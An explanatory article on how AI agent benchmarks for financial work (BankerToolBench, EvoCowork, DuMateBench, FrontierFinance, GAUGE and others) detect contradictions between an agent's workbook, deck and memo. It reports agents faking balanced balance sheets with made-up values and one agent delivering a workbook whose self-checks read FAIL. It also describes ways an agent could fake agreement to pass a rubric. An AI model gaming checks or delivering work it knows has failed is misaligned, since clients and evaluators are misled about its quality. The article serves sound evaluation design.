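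The same arithmetic also prevents false alarms. Lau and colleagues publish part of a reference solution, a merger model that an experienced banker built for Raytheon and General Dynamics. It shows earnings per share rising by $0.70, from $4.85 before the merger to $5.56 after it. Subtracting the displayed figures gives $0.71, so a grader that required an exact match would have marked the model down. Each of the three figures may be off by up to half a cent because of rounding, so the allowance is 1.5 cents and the model is consistent.

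Ratios of heavily rounded figures can be too imprecise to reveal a contradiction. If a memo has revenue rising from $0.41bn to $0.43bn, growth could be anywhere from 2.4% to 7.4%, and a deck could give 3% or 7% without failing the check. The grader should use the workbook's exact cells where it can. The range is also wider than necessary if the same figure appears twice in a formula, as in (revenue − costs) ÷ revenue. Rewriting that as 1 − costs ÷ revenue avoids this.

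### Assumptions need a stricter rule

The workbook's 9.5% discount rate and the memo's 10% pass the rounding test because the gap between them, half a percentage point, equals the allowance. Yet most readers who saw both would conclude that somebody had changed the rate in one file and forgotten to update the other.

Unlike revenue, the discount rate is a number the analyst chose. Readers expect a memo to round revenue, but they expect it to give the discount rate as the analyst entered it, partly because they may want to reproduce the valuation. A sensible rule is that every file must give an assumption to the same precision as the workbook's input cell. Under this rule, the memo's "10%" fails and "9.5%" passes.

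This rule will also flag some harmless shorthand, such as a memo that gives a tax rate of 25% when the workbook's input is 24.9%. To check whether a difference matters, the grader can enter the memo's rate in a copy of the workbook, recalculate, and see whether any of the main results change as displayed. This only works if the workbook contains live formulas. Lau and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 had typed in most of the key values in its financial models, and typed-in values don't update when an input changes.

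### Claims in words

To check a sentence such as "margins are falling", the grader first has to turn it into a numerical test that specifies the metric, the years and a definition of "falling". The strictest definition requires each year's margin to be lower than the previous year's. A looser one requires only that the last margin be lower than the first. In the invented workbook, margins rise every year, so the claim fails under both definitions.

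The definitions give different results for a series such as 21.4%, 20.6%, 20.9%, 20.1%, which ends lower but rises once on the way. Most people would accept "falling" as a description of it. The grader should report a contradiction only if the claim fails under every reasonable reading, both of "falling" and of which years the claim covers. The invented memo doesn't specify any years, so if margins had fallen over the three years before the forecast, the sentence might refer to those years, and the defect would be the missing dates.

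Many other claims can be translated in the same way:

| Claim | Possible test |
|---|---|
| "Revenue doubles by 2030" | 2030 revenue is between 1.9 and 2.1 times 2026 revenue |
| "Most revenue comes from subscriptions" | Subscriptions are more than half of total revenue |
| "Europe is the largest market" | European revenue exceeds that of every other region |
| "Costs are stable" | No year's costs differ from the previous year's by more than 2% |

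The thresholds in the first and last rows are judgment calls, and it is better to fix them before seeing the numbers.

Claims about causes are harder to check. In the German report, the notes attribute the fall in cash mainly to a dividend of EUR 5.5 million. The balance sheet shows that cash fell by only EUR 2.4 million, so other cash must have come in during the year. The explanation may well be right, but comparing the two figures can't confirm it or rule it out.

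A language model could also judge the sentence directly against the evidence, without a numerical test. Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, tried this on 2,335 claims from fact-checking, climate and science datasets. An AI agent labelled each claim as supported, contradicted, lacking evidence or having mixed evidence. It recognised 81% of the contradicted claims but only 23% of the mixed ones, and it sent a third of the supported claims back to the author for review. None of the datasets involved business files, so the error rates for a memo and a workbook could be quite different. Still, false alarms on a third of supported claims are a good reason to have the model write a numerical test and run the arithmetic in code.

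### Periods and definitions

Arithmetic alone can't settle whether Lau and colleagues' conflicting revenue figures, $189.5 billion for the last twelve months and $201.0 billion for 2025, contradict each other. Both are given to the nearest $0.1 billion, so rounding can explain a difference of at most $0.1 billion, and they differ by $11.5 billion. A check also has to establish whether the two periods are the same.

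"Last twelve months" is not a fixed period. Bankers usually calculate it by taking the last full financial year, adding the months reported since, and subtracting the same months of the year before. Another task in the benchmark specifies the twelve months to September 2025. If the $189.5 billion also ran to September and the company's financial year ended in December, the two figures would differ only in which final quarter they include:

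2025 revenue − revenue to September 2025 = fourth quarter of 2025 − fourth quarter of 2024

Both figures could then be right if fourth-quarter revenue grew by $11.5 billion. The company's quarterly revenue averages around $50 billion, so that would be growth of roughly 25% in one year. This is possible, and anyone with the quarterly accounts could check it.

However, the deck marks the 2025 figure as actual, which implies that the company had already reported the whole year. An up-to-date figure for the last twelve months would then cover a period ending in December or later. A period ending in September would be out of date, and one ending in December would be identical to the 2025 period, so the figures would contradict each other. Both figures can be correct and up to date only if the last twelve months ran into 2026 and revenue in the new months was $11.5 billion lower than in the same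 months of 2025.

In its published reasoning, the automated grader compares the two amounts without giving an end date for either period. Its verdict is probably right, but the criterion already included the assumption that the two figures should match. To reach the verdict independently, a grader would need the end date of each period, the end of the company's financial year, and the quarterly revenues. If it can't find them, it should label the figures "not comparable" and note that the deck doesn't date its figure, so that an agent can't escape the check by leaving out its labels.

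A grader should be similarly cautious about attributing a mismatch to different definitions, and should accept an adjusted figure only if a file in the bundle defines the adjustment, for example in a line for adjusted EBITDA. The $4.7 million of restructuring costs would explain the deck's 22% margin, but so would any other adjustment between about $2.7 million and $6.8 million. If a workbook lists ten one-off items, there are 1,023 ways to add back one or more of them, and a grader that tries them all will probably find one that fits.

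### A program that checks a schedule

*Verify by Doing* includes a complete numerical consistency check that its grader wrote and ran. An agent had produced a workbook with a plan for clearing a backlog of welding work. Each week's balance should equal the previous balance plus that week's capacity minus that week's demand, all in hours. In outline, the program was:

```
balance = -438.81
for each week from 4 to 16:
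    balance = balance + capacity - demand
    print the week, this balance and the workbook's balance
```

The calculated and stored balances agreed in all thirteen weeks. The balance was −21.4 hours in week 13 and +19.1 in week 14, so the plan clears the backlog in week 14.

The program prints the two balances side by side and leaves the comparison to the model that reads the output. A more robust version would apply the rounding test in code. The program also opened the workbook in a mode that returns formulas as text, but it got numbers, so the agent had apparently typed in the balances instead of using formulas. The balances match now, but they will be wrong as soon as someone changes a week's capacity.

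All the inputs except the opening backlog came from the same workbook, so this is a check within one file. It would become a cross-file check if the grader compared week 14 with the completion date in an accompanying memo, or the weekly demand with the client's order list.

Figures can also add up correctly when some of them are in the wrong place. In another of Lin and colleagues' tasks, a budget had to divide a tour's costs between the tour manager and a production company. Nine sums and seven after-tax figures were arithmetically consistent, but the grader would have to check the source records to establish that each cost was assigned to the right payer. In a third task, the grader mistook the time a file was saved for the date of the report. It put all six invoices in the most overdue category and chose a wrong answer over a correct one.

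Lin and colleagues' full method scored 82.4% on 133 professional tasks, and a version that could not inspect the files with tools scored 80.5%. This is only weak evidence for using such tools to check consistency, because the scores varied by about one to two points between runs and covered every kind of requirement, not only consistency.

### Counting root causes

One outdated input can produce many contradictions. Suppose the client cuts its 2026 revenue forecast, and the workbook and memo use the new figure but the deck still uses the old one. If the deck gives the old figure three times and the other two files give the new one four times in total, there are 12 contradictory pairs. If the deck and the workbook also give different figures for revenue growth, EBITDA and the company's value, once each per file, there are 15.

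The number of contradictory pairs depends mostly on how often the files repeat the same figures. Grouping the 15 pairs by quantity leaves four contradictions (revenue, growth, EBITDA and value), and all four trace back to one missed update. A grader that reports only "15 contradictions" makes that single mistake look like careless work throughout. A later section discusses which of these counts should determine the score.

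The grader can test for a common cause by putting the deck's $412 million back into a copy of the workbook and recalculating. If the deck's growth, EBITDA and value all reappear, within rounding, the old forecast could have caused all the mismatches, though a different change might produce the same figures. If the value still differs, there is at least one other mistake. Like the test for assumptions, this test requires live formulas.

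A useful report gives the cause and lists every figure that needs correcting. In the TIBCO sale, for example, fixing the double-counted shares would not have corrected the termination fee, which should have been $114.0 million instead of $116.7 million.

Sometimes the cause of a contradiction lies outside the bundle. In an accounting task from *Verify by Doing*, one attempt recorded $80,000 of revenue and another recorded $40,000. The first relied on a schedule that marked a project milestone as complete. In a newer message, the revenue manager said the milestone had slipped to March and its revenue should not be counted yet. The grader found this message among those the first agent could have read. Without it, the grader would have known that the totals differed but not why.

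The agent's log can also help. Lau and colleagues had a language model read the log of each failed attempt and mark the earliest clearly wrong step, because one early mistake can affect everything after it. For GPT-5.4, 41% of failures began with faulty code or spreadsheet formulas and 27% with faulty reasoning. These figures cover all kinds of failures, so they don't show what usually causes contradictions between files.

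## How do benchmarks grade several files together?

To reward agreement between files, a benchmark's designers have to decide which figures to compare and who should compare them. They can write the comparisons into a rubric, program them separately for each task, leave them to the grader's judgment, or leave them out. Recent benchmarks differ widely in their approach, and readers can't tell from the overall scores which one a benchmark uses.

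### Tasks from investment banks

BankerToolBench includes the comparisons between files in its rubrics. Lau and colleagues built it with 502 current and former investment bankers. They surveyed or interviewed 330 about their work, and the other 172 spent more than 5,700 hours writing, solving and reviewing tasks. The researchers based the mix of tasks on one survey, in which bankers estimated how often they did each kind of work and how long it took. Of the 100 tasks, 62 concern mergers and acquisitions and 19 concern deals financed largely with debt. The most common single task type is a discounted cash flow valuation. Bankers took an average of five hours per task, and up to 21.

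In each task, the agent receives a request like one a senior banker would send, usually with some data files, and can look up market data and company filings. All the information ends at a fixed historical date, so later models get no advantage from newer data.

Lau and colleagues count 86 tasks that require an Excel file, 35 of which require nothing else, so the other 51 combine a spreadsheet with at least one other format. Of those 51, 36 require Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Some of the PDFs are exported copies of a deck or workbook, which can contradict the original only if the agent edits the original after exporting. Only one task asks for a Word document, so the invented example's combination of a workbook, a deck and a separately written memo is probably not typical of the benchmark.

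### How the bankers wrote the rubrics

The rubrics took several attempts to develop. At first, committees of bankers graded each other's work and that of AI agents without fixed criteria. Different bankers pointed out different flaws in the same files, which is one reason the rubrics grew so long. But the committees struggled to agree, and similar tasks ended up with quite different rubrics. Lau and colleagues then gave the bankers draft criteria written by a language model, templates for each type of task, and target weights for each category.

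In the final process, a banker writes the request, does the task, compares the result with an AI agent's attempt, and then writes the rubric. A second banker reviews everything, and the two revise it until both are satisfied. Two more bankers then accept or reject the task. Among other things, they check that each criterion is objective, makes sense on its own, covers a single point and doesn't duplicate another.

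Each criterion has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) or 10 (critical). The task's score is:

score = 100 × (total weight of the criteria met) ÷ (total weight of all criteria)

If a rubric had only four criteria, weighted 10, 5, 3 and 1, an agent that failed just the criterion weighted 5 would score 14 ÷ 19, or about 74%. The benchmark score is the average over all 100 tasks.

Every criterion also belongs to one of six categories. The counts below come from 13 tasks that Lau and colleagues used to compare their automated grader with human bankers.

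| Category | What it covers | Criteria in the 13 tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client Readiness & Presentation | Formatting, structure, naming, polish | 466 | 34% |
| Technical Correctness | Method, working formulas, accuracy of key figures | 354 | 26% |
| Instruction Following | Files, assumptions and formats that the request specifies | 229 | 17% |
| Transparency & Auditability | Sources, disclosed assumptions and judgment calls | 161 | 12% |
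| Internal Consistency | Matching names, terms, numbers and formulas | 135 | 10% |
| Risk & Compliance | Risks, caveats, legal disclaimers | 11 | 1% |

About one criterion in ten in the sample, or roughly ten per task, concerned Internal Consistency. The shares may differ somewhat for the whole benchmark, which averages 150 criteria per task compared with 104 in the sample. They are also based on the number of criteria, not their weight.

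### Why the Internal Consistency score is not a cross-file rate

Lau and colleagues define Internal Consistency as whether names, terminology, numbers and formulas match across files, across the tabs of a workbook, and across slides. A single file can therefore fail, as when a deck gives revenue as $412 million on slide 4 and $398 million on slide 9, or a workbook calls the same business unit "Europe" on one tab and "EMEA" on another. Their published example of a failure, the pitch book with two revenue figures, is a contradiction within one deck. In the 35 tasks that require only Excel files, the category must mostly cover agreement within a workbook.

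The category score therefore doesn't show how often one file contradicts another. It could also miss some contradictions between files, because a banker might have put a criterion such as "the deck uses the revenue from the model" under Technical Correctness or Instruction Following. To measure how often files contradict each other, someone would have to mark each rubric criterion that compares two files and recompute the scores on those criteria alone, which would be much less work than building a new benchmark.

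### How the models scored

Lau and colleagues tested nine models, all from the spring of 2026 or earlier. GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score, 58.1, followed by GPT-5.2 (56.1), Gemini 3.1 Pro (53.6) and Claude Opus 4.6 (53.2). Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest, 29.4. Newer models would probably do better.

GPT-5.4 also scored highest on Internal Consistency. The ranking varied by category, with Claude Opus 4.6 first on Client Readiness and Risk & Compliance. But when Lau and colleagues tripled the weight of every Internal Consistency criterion, the overall ranking of the nine models did not change. A developer who only wants to know which model is best would therefore learn little from giving consistency more weight. Banks need a different measure to decide whether they can send out the files.

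GPT-5.4 met every critical criterion on 2% of tasks, and no other model did so on more than 1%. Lau and colleagues asked 21 bankers to rate work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The bankers gave 172 ratings and never judged a deliverable ready to send as it was. The researchers found from these ratings that a score of 80 best separated work needing at most light edits from the rest. GPT-5.4 reached that score on 16% of tasks.

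Some of the failures might have come from unfamiliarity with banking conventions, so Lau and colleagues added background knowledge and formatting guidance to the requests. Scores rose significantly, but errors remained, including inconsistencies between files. Lau and colleagues suggest the limit on how much text a model can work with at once as a possible explanation for future study. In a long task, the harness, the software around the model, summarises earlier work to make room. An agent that builds the deck hours after the workbook may then be working from a summary of its own figures. Nobody has yet tested whether this causes the contradictions.

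### A separate program for each task

*EVOCOWORK* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relies much more on code. It has 240 tasks, 60 each for presentations, documents, spreadsheets and "cross-office" work, in which agents produce several related files. The cross-office tasks require 343 files in total, almost six per task. The simplest involve moving a table or chart from one file into another, and the most complex require a complete package, such as one for hiring or compliance. Of the 60 cross-office tasks, 40 are human-resources tasks adapted from an older benchmark, AutomationBench, and only a handful concern finance, so the results may not carry over to valuation bundles.

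For every task, the researchers fix the input files, specify exactly which files the agent must deliver, and write a program that grades those files. Depending on the task, the program checks facts, formulas, whether tables and charts are editable, and whether the files agree. The agent can't see the program or the reference answers. This approach suits consistency checks because the program's author knows which files to expect and which facts they should share. In a task based on the invented bundle, the author could require a cell named "discount_rate" in the workbook and a line beginning "Discount rate:" in the memo, then compare the two with a few lines of code. A real client's request would rarely be so specific.

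Liu and colleagues illustrate the process with an audit that requires four files. They build the task from a public one, prepare a reference solution, and confirm that the solution and the grading rules work. Then they grade agents' files for correctness, editability and consistency across the four. Checking even one total that appears in all four files requires up to six comparisons, one for each pair, or three if the program compares each of the other files with the workbook.

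For all 60 cross-office tasks, they also ran the program on three sets of files: the reference solution, an empty folder, and files with corrupted contents. It gave full marks to the first and zero to the other two every time. These tests show that the programs run properly and reject obvious failures, but a program that ignored contradictions could also pass them. A more direct test would be to change one figure in one file of the reference solution and see whether the score fell.

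Code cannot easily judge whether a slide looks good, so 36 of the 60 cross-office tasks also have a visual score from a vision model:

task score = 0.7 × code score + 0.3 × visual score

The other 24 tasks use the code score alone. For a task that uses both scores, suppose an agent's files get a code score of 0.8 and a visual score of 0.9. The task score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.83. If a contradiction between the files lowered the code score by 0.1, the task score would fall to 0.76. The visual score would not change, because the vision model assesses things like spacing, layout and professional appearance, and a deck with a wrong figure can still look excellent.

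### Low scores and few recorded contradictions

Agents did badly on the cross-office tasks. Of the model and harness combinations that Liu and colleagues tested on all 240 tasks, GLM 5.3 in Claude Code scored highest overall, with 42.3, but scored 30.6 on cross-office tasks. On the 12 hardest cross-office tasks, five models, including GPT6 Astra and Kimi K3, scored between 3.5 and 6.1 out of 100.

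Among the recorded failures, wrong facts or calculations were much more common than contradictions between files. Liu and colleagues sorted the failed checks into seven categories. In the comparison across all 240 tasks, wrong facts or calculations affected between 15% and 56% of tasks, depending on the model and harness, while cross-file inconsistency affected at most 2.5% (six tasks).

The 2.5% rate may understate how often files in a multi-file deliverable contradict each other, because most of the 240 tasks have only one output file. If all six cases were among the 60 cross-office tasks, the rate there would be 10%. Contradictions also go unrecorded when files are missing. GLM 5.3 in the OpenCode harness had no recorded cross-file inconsistencies, but it failed to deliver at least one required file in 87% of cross-office tasks. The figures also depend on what each program checks. If it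 compares both the report and the workbook with a reference answer, a report with the wrong total may count as a factual error even though it also contradicts the workbook.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether agents improve at multi-file work by practising on one file type at a time. They kept the model fixed and used two methods to revise its harness based on feedback from 90 presentation, document and spreadsheet tasks. ACE, which adds written advice based on experience, raised scores by 4.9 points on new tasks of the same kinds but by only 0.03 points on cross-office tasks. AHE, which rewrites the harness's instructions and code, raised scores by 2.6 points on the same new tasks but lowered them by 1.7 points on cross-office tasks.

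The AHE result is hard to interpret because one of its revisions contained a bug that crashed 17 of the 60 cross-office runs. In the other 43, AHE beat the original harness by 4.9 points on the same tasks, although the researchers separated out the crashed runs only after seeing the failures. The main evidence that skills learned on single files don't transfer to bundles is therefore the ACE result, which comes from a single evaluation of one version.

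### A separate rubric for each file

*DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) grades each file on its own. It has 200 tasks reconstructed from real user sessions on DuMate, a commercial agent platform. Many of the tasks call for more than one file, and 197 of them have rubrics for individual files, 454 in total.

The grading combines a checklist with a model judge. The checklist has about six items per task, which test, for example, whether a file exists, opens properly and contains required content. The judge then uses a separate rubric for each file, scoring about five criteria from 0 to 4. The checklist counts for 30% of the final score, and the average of the judge's file scores counts for 70%. EvoCowork does almost the reverse, giving code at least 70% of the weight.

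Suppose the invented bundle passed the whole checklist, and the judge gave the workbook 0.90, the deck 0.95 and the memo 0.85. The average is 0.90, so the final score is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.93. If the agent corrected the memo's discount rate from 10% to 9.5%, the two files would agree, but the formula has no term for agreement between files. The score would rise only if the judge already had a reason to mark down the memo based on the memo alone.

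Niu and colleagues describe no step that compares one output file with another. The judge can consult reference material, but they fix it before any agent runs, so it can't include the other files the agent produced. Of the 1,257 checklist items, 33 (less than 3%) use "specialized" tests that Niu and colleagues do not explain, and some of those might compare files.

The benchmark can catch contradictions between an agent's output and the user's documents. In one task, the agent had to write a report for investors and keep every figure consistent with the supplied Word files. The report gave 2,000 shares per trading lot instead of the 2,500 in the source. A grader with the source documents can find this error by reading only one output file. It needs a second output file only for figures the agent worked out itself, such as forecasts or valuations, because no source document contains them.

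### A financial model with an investment memo

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) has only 25 tasks, but they are larger. The professionals who completed ten of them needed 18 hours on average. Twenty of the tasks require only an Excel model. The other five concern leveraged buyouts, in which an investor buys a company largely with borrowed money, and also require an investment memo in PowerPoint.

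One task concerns the buyout of the video game company Electronic Arts. The request sets an offer price of $210 a share, 260 million shares, and two loans of $12 billion and $6 billion. The agent then forecasts the business for five years and calculates the investor's return. The agent's memo must present the deal terms and help an investment committee decide whether to make a binding offer.

A grader can check some figures in the two files against the request. If the memo prices the shares at anything other than $54.6 billion (210 × 260 million), it is wrong, whatever the model contains. But the expected return depends on the agent's own forecast, so no outside document has the right answer. The committee would probably consider it one of the most important numbers in the memo. If the model gives a return of 18% and the memo gives 22%, a grader can find the discrepancy only by comparing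 the two files.

The request describes the memo as a synthesis of the financial analysis but doesn't explicitly require the memo and the model to use the same figures. It is much stricter within the workbook, where it requires visible balance checks, formulas that trace back to marked inputs, and links between sections instead of repeated calculations.

The rubric for buyout tasks has nine categories. Human graders assessed ten of the benchmark's 25 tasks, including two buyouts. A model judge assessed all 25, one rubric category at a time. It had special tools for searching company filings and reading Excel files, but none for slides. A version of the judge without the rubric received general instructions, which covered inspecting the Excel workbook but didn't mention the memo.

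Krumdick and colleagues report one overall score per task. On the Electronic Arts task, GPT-5.4 scored 77.1% and the human expert 72.2%. Neither score shows whether the memo matched the financial model. That would require a separate grade for whether a few shared figures agree, such as the purchase price, debt, forecast earnings and return.

### Does GDPval have multi-file tasks?

In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of work from 44 occupations, human experts compare deliverables for the same task and choose the better one. Lau and colleagues state that GDPval has no multi-file deliverables, but their comparison covers only the finance-related part of each benchmark, so it can't rule them out in GDPval's other occupations.

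Krumdick and colleagues list more than two output formats for GDPval, but this doesn't contradict the claim because they count formats across the whole benchmark. If one task asks for a spreadsheet and another for a video, the benchmark has several formats even though neither task requires several files. Counting the files required in each task would settle the question, but neither comparison does that.

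Even if some GDPval tasks require bundles of files, choosing between two deliverables is a weak way to measure consistency. An expert who opens all the files may notice that a deck contradicts its workbook and prefer the other submission, or may still prefer the inconsistent one because its analysis is better. The recorded preference doesn't show whether there was a contradiction.

Lau and colleagues make a related criticism of APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks in banking, consulting and law. Only 17% of its investment banking tasks require the agent to produce a file, and its rubrics have fewer than three criteria on average, which leaves little room for cross-file checks.

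### Writing a good cross-file criterion

For a rubric to catch contradictions, someone has to write criteria that a grader can apply in the same way to every agent's files. Here is a poor one for the invented bundle:

> The workbook, deck and memo are consistent with each other.

The grader has to choose which figures to compare. A grader that picks revenue will find three matching figures and may stop there. Another may mark the criterion as unmet because $0.41 billion is not exactly $412 million. An agent whose files contain one contradiction gets the same result as an agent whose files contain twenty, and the developer learns nothing about what went wrong.

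A better criterion covers one figure:

> The deck's base-case EBITDA margin for 2026 equals the workbook's 2026 EBITDA divided by its 2026 revenue, rounded to the precision shown in the deck. A margin labelled "adjusted" also passes if the workbook defines the adjustment and the adjusted figures give that margin. If either file lacks the necessary figures, the criterion is unmet.

The workbook's margin of 20.9% rounds to 21%, but the deck shows 22% with no label, so the criterion is not met. Two graders who read the files correctly should agree on this.

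The criterion doesn't specify a cell or slide because every agent will lay out its files differently. It also doesn't specify 20.9%, because another agent might forecast a margin of 24%, and its files agree if the deck and workbook both show 24%. A separate criterion would assess whether 24% is a sensible forecast.

BankerToolBench combines a consistency check and an answer-key check in its criterion for total funding in the Raytheon and General Dynamics merger model. The deal's sources (where the money comes from) must equal its uses (what the money pays for), and both totals must be close to the answer key. The automated grader marked the criterion as met but recorded only the cell with the total uses as evidence. The sources may well have matched, but the published evidence doesn't show it. Separate criteria would have made the grader record evidence for each check.

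The last sentence of the better criterion deals with missing figures. A grader that can only choose between met and unmet can't record "missing" or "not comparable", so the criterion must say which verdict to give. Otherwise an agent could pass by leaving the margin out of the deck. DuMateBench has a separate mark for criteria that the judge can't assess, and they earn no points. This affects the score in the same way as an unmet verdict but records why the criterion earned nothing.

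Specific criteria cover only the figures that the author thought of. The margin criterion would not catch the memo's 10% discount rate or its claim that margins are falling. A rubric for this bundle should have separate criteria for revenue, the discount rate, the valuation and any stated trends. It could end with a broad criterion that requires the grader to look for other contradictions and give the location and value of both figures for each one. Requiring this evidence makes a broad criterion much more useful because the author can check what the grader found.

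Agreement is also easy to fake. Krumdick and colleagues found that agents often made balance sheets balance by inserting implausible, made-up values. An agent could similarly fake a 22% margin by typing 22% into the workbook next to the correct calculation, or by changing EBITDA until the margin came out at 22%. The margin criterion prevents the first method because it uses EBITDA and revenue instead of a typed-in margin, but it can't prevent the second, so the rubric also needs a criterion that traces EBITDA back to its inputs.

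The table compares how the benchmarks handle these checks.

| Benchmark | Who can compare the files | By what means | Which figures the comparison covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankerToolBench | An agentic judge with access to all the files | Written criteria, each met or unmet | Those that the bankers chose for each task, including many within a single file |
| EvoCowork | A program written for each task | Code, plus a vision model for appearance in some tasks | Those that the program's author chose |
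| DuMateBench | No grader, according to the published method | A checklist for each task and a separate rubric for each file | None between output files, but some between an output and the user's documents |
| FrontierFinance | Human graders or a model judge, in the five buyout tasks | One rubric for each type of financial model | The request for the Electronic Arts task does not specify any |
| GDPval | Human experts, if a task has several files | A choice between deliverables | Whatever the expert notices |

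## How much should one contradiction lower the score?

A benchmark can count a contradiction between files as one failed criterion among many, or use it to limit the score of the whole bundle. The same files can score almost 40 points apart under these two approaches.

### Averages and gates

In a weighted average, such as the one in BankerToolBench, a failed criterion costs its share of the total weight:

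points lost = 100 × (weight of the failed criterion) ÷ (total weight of all criteria)

A criterion of weight 5 in a rubric that totals 600 therefore costs 0.8 points.

A *gate* is a rule that caps or fails the whole score when a serious defect is found:

final score = the weighted average or the lowest cap among the triggered gates, whichever is lower

Suppose a rubric for the invented bundle has a total weight of 600. The bundle fails the criteria for the deck's margin (weight 5), the memo's discount rate (5), the claim that margins are falling (5) and the caveat about the largest customer (3). It meets all the others, so it loses 18 ÷ 600, or 3 points out of 100. The table compares it with three other bundles, using a gate that any contradiction triggers.

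| | Weighted average | With a cap of 60 | With a cap of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented bundle | 97.0 | 60 | 0 |
| The same bundle with only the discount rate wrong | 99.2 | 60 | 0 |
| A consistent bundle with ten formatting faults of weight 3 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| A weak bundle that also contradicts itself | 65.0 | 60 | 0 |

The invented bundle, with its conflicting discount rates, has a higher average score than the consistent one with formatting faults. Most clients would prefer the consistent bundle, because they can tolerate untidy slides but can't use a valuation until they know which discount rate is right.

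A heavier weight doesn't solve this. For the discount rate criterion to lower the score by 40 points, it would need a weight of about 397, with the other criteria totaling 595. An agent would then earn 40 points just for writing 9.5% in both files, however bad the rest of its work. A gate takes points away without awarding any for agreement. In DeliverBench, Liu and colleagues also use negative weights, which subtract points if a specified failure occurs but add none otherwise. Their largest negative weight is 10, though, which would lower the score by only 1.7 points in a rubric whose positive weights total 600.

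Averages also depend on the rubric's author choosing sensible weights. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined 48 expert-written rubrics in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* and found that ten gave more weight to requirements that an expert panel considered less essential.

### How GAUGE scores a valuation

GAUGE, the benchmark that Lu and colleagues present in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, combines an average with gates. Its 196 tasks come from a collection of 1,001 valuation workbooks by practising analysts. In each task, the agent acts as a junior analyst. It receives three years of a company's accounts and any guidance from management, has no internet access, and has to deliver three files:

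- a workbook with eleven sheets, including the financial statements, the discount rate, the valuation and a page of self-checks, in which every forecast is a live formula
- a short investment memo with three to five testable claims that include numbers
- an assumptions file that gives the name, value and source of every key assumption, where the source is usually a cell in the workbook

The instructions require the memo's headline numbers, such as the implied share price and earnings per share, to match the workbook. Every number in the memo must also appear in the assumptions file.

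Lu and colleagues call their 56 criteria *facets*. A facet earns 0 for a fail, 60 for a pass and 100 for excellent work, but the 29 facets that code checks can't earn more than 60. The facets belong to five groups, covering reading the inputs, building the model, forecasting, valuation and communication. The overall score is the average of the five group scores, each of which is an average of subgroup scores. Facets that don't apply to a company don't count, so a bank doesn't lose points for lacking a calculation that nobody uses for banks.

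One facet tests whether the memo matches the workbook. Code passes the facet if every headline number agrees within rounding. The facet's subgroup has three facets, its group has three subgroups, and there are five groups, so the facet normally determines 1/45 of the score. Failing it lowers the score by 60 ÷ 45, or about 1.3 points.

Lu and colleagues chart each agent's pass rate on this facet but don't give or discuss an overall rate. Of the 1,011 runs that produced a valid workbook, 179 had no memo in the required location, which left nothing to compare.

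### The eight gates

A mismatch between the memo and the workbook is not one of GAUGE's eight gates. Code determines whether each gate applies.

| Defect | What triggers the gate | Score cap |
|---|---|---|
| Use of later information | A forecast formula depends on data from after the task's cut-off date | 35 |
| Unbalanced balance sheet | The two sides differ by more than 0.1% in any forecast year | 40 |
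| Cash that doesn't tie | Closing cash in the cash flow statement and the balance sheet differ by more than 0.5% | 45 |
| Typed-in forecasts | More than 10% of forecast cells contain numbers instead of formulas | 50 |
| Source that doesn't exist | An assumption cites a missing sheet or an empty cell | 50 |
| Segments that don't add up | The business segments and the company total differ by more than 1%, with no explanation | 55 |
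| Unresolved circular reference | The workbook shows errors or can't finish calculating interest | 60 |
| Faulty step from company value to share value | The step is missing or treats cash, debt or other claims wrongly | 60 |

Only the gate for sources compares two of the agent's files. It checks that the cited cell exists and isn't empty, but not that the values match. An assumptions file could list a discount rate of 10% and cite a cell containing 9.5% without triggering the gate.

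One run shows both the value of the gates and this gap. DeepSeek V4 Flash built a valuation of Verizon that passed 24 of the 25 facets scored. The one failure was the balance sheet, whose two sides differed by 21–22% of total assets in all five forecast years. The agent's self-check page displayed "FAIL" five times, and the agent delivered the workbook anyway. GAUGE's average for this work was 69.6, and an equal-weight average would have been 60. The balance-sheet gate reduced the score to 40.

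The memo for the same run valued Verizon at about $35–42 a share, close to its market price of $39.92. The workbook valued it at $108.57, almost three times the market price. Someone who read only the memo would conclude that the shares were fairly priced. This contradiction did not lower the score, because the balance sheet was the only facet that failed. The memo gave its range in the fourth of its claims, so the code may not have treated it as a headline number. Even if the facet covering this contradiction had failed, the final score would still have been 40, because deductions that leave a score above the cap do not change the final result.

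### What the gates changed

Lu and colleagues tested 24 agents on 48 of the tasks, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 53.4. They also tested 55 people on tasks under the same scoring rules. Senior analysts averaged 88.3, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. Every agent passed a larger share of the mechanical construction facets than of the financial judgment facets, with a median gap of 26 percentage points. The gap for senior analysts was 3.6 points.

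Claude Fable 5 triggered at least one gate on 10% of the tasks it completed, GPT-5.6 Sol on 46%, and three weaker agents on 88%. But the gates lowered each agent's overall score by at most 4.2 points. Most agents scored in the 30s or 40s, so a cap of 50 or 60 often had no effect. The same gates will matter more as agents improve, because a cap of 40 lowers a score of 90 by 50 points.

The gates had little effect on the ranking. Among the 24 agents, replacing the gates with a simple average reversed the order of 11 of the 276 pairs, or 4%. In 10 of those 11, the average favoured the agent that triggered gates more often. Lu and colleagues conclude that averages reward structurally broken workbooks. That is partly true by construction, since removing a penalty usually helps the agents that incurred it most. The Verizon workbook is better evidence for gates, because a reader can see that a score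 of 69.6 was too high for a model with a gap of more than $80 billion in its balance sheet.

### When no answer key is fair

Lu and colleagues don't rely on a single answer key because professionals disagree so much. The median score of 0.33 mentioned earlier comes from comparing 108 pairs of models for the same company on up to nine quantities. Even with tolerances four times as wide, a third of the pairs scored below 0.70. The discount rates were within half a percentage point of each other in just 13% of the pairs where both models stated one. In 14 pairs based on the same year's accounts, the share prices were never within 10% of each other.

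GAUGE therefore gives full marks to any discount rate that is within 3.74 percentage points of the reference analyst's and also within the usual range for the industry. If the reference analyst had used 9.5% for the invented company, the accepted range could extend from about 5.8% to 13.2%. The workbook's 9.5% and the memo's 10% would both fall well inside it.

The range has to be this wide to be fair to competent analysts, which makes it useless for finding the contradiction. But a grader can be lenient about the rate itself and still require the two files to match exactly, because no reasonable difference of opinion explains why one valuation should use two rates.

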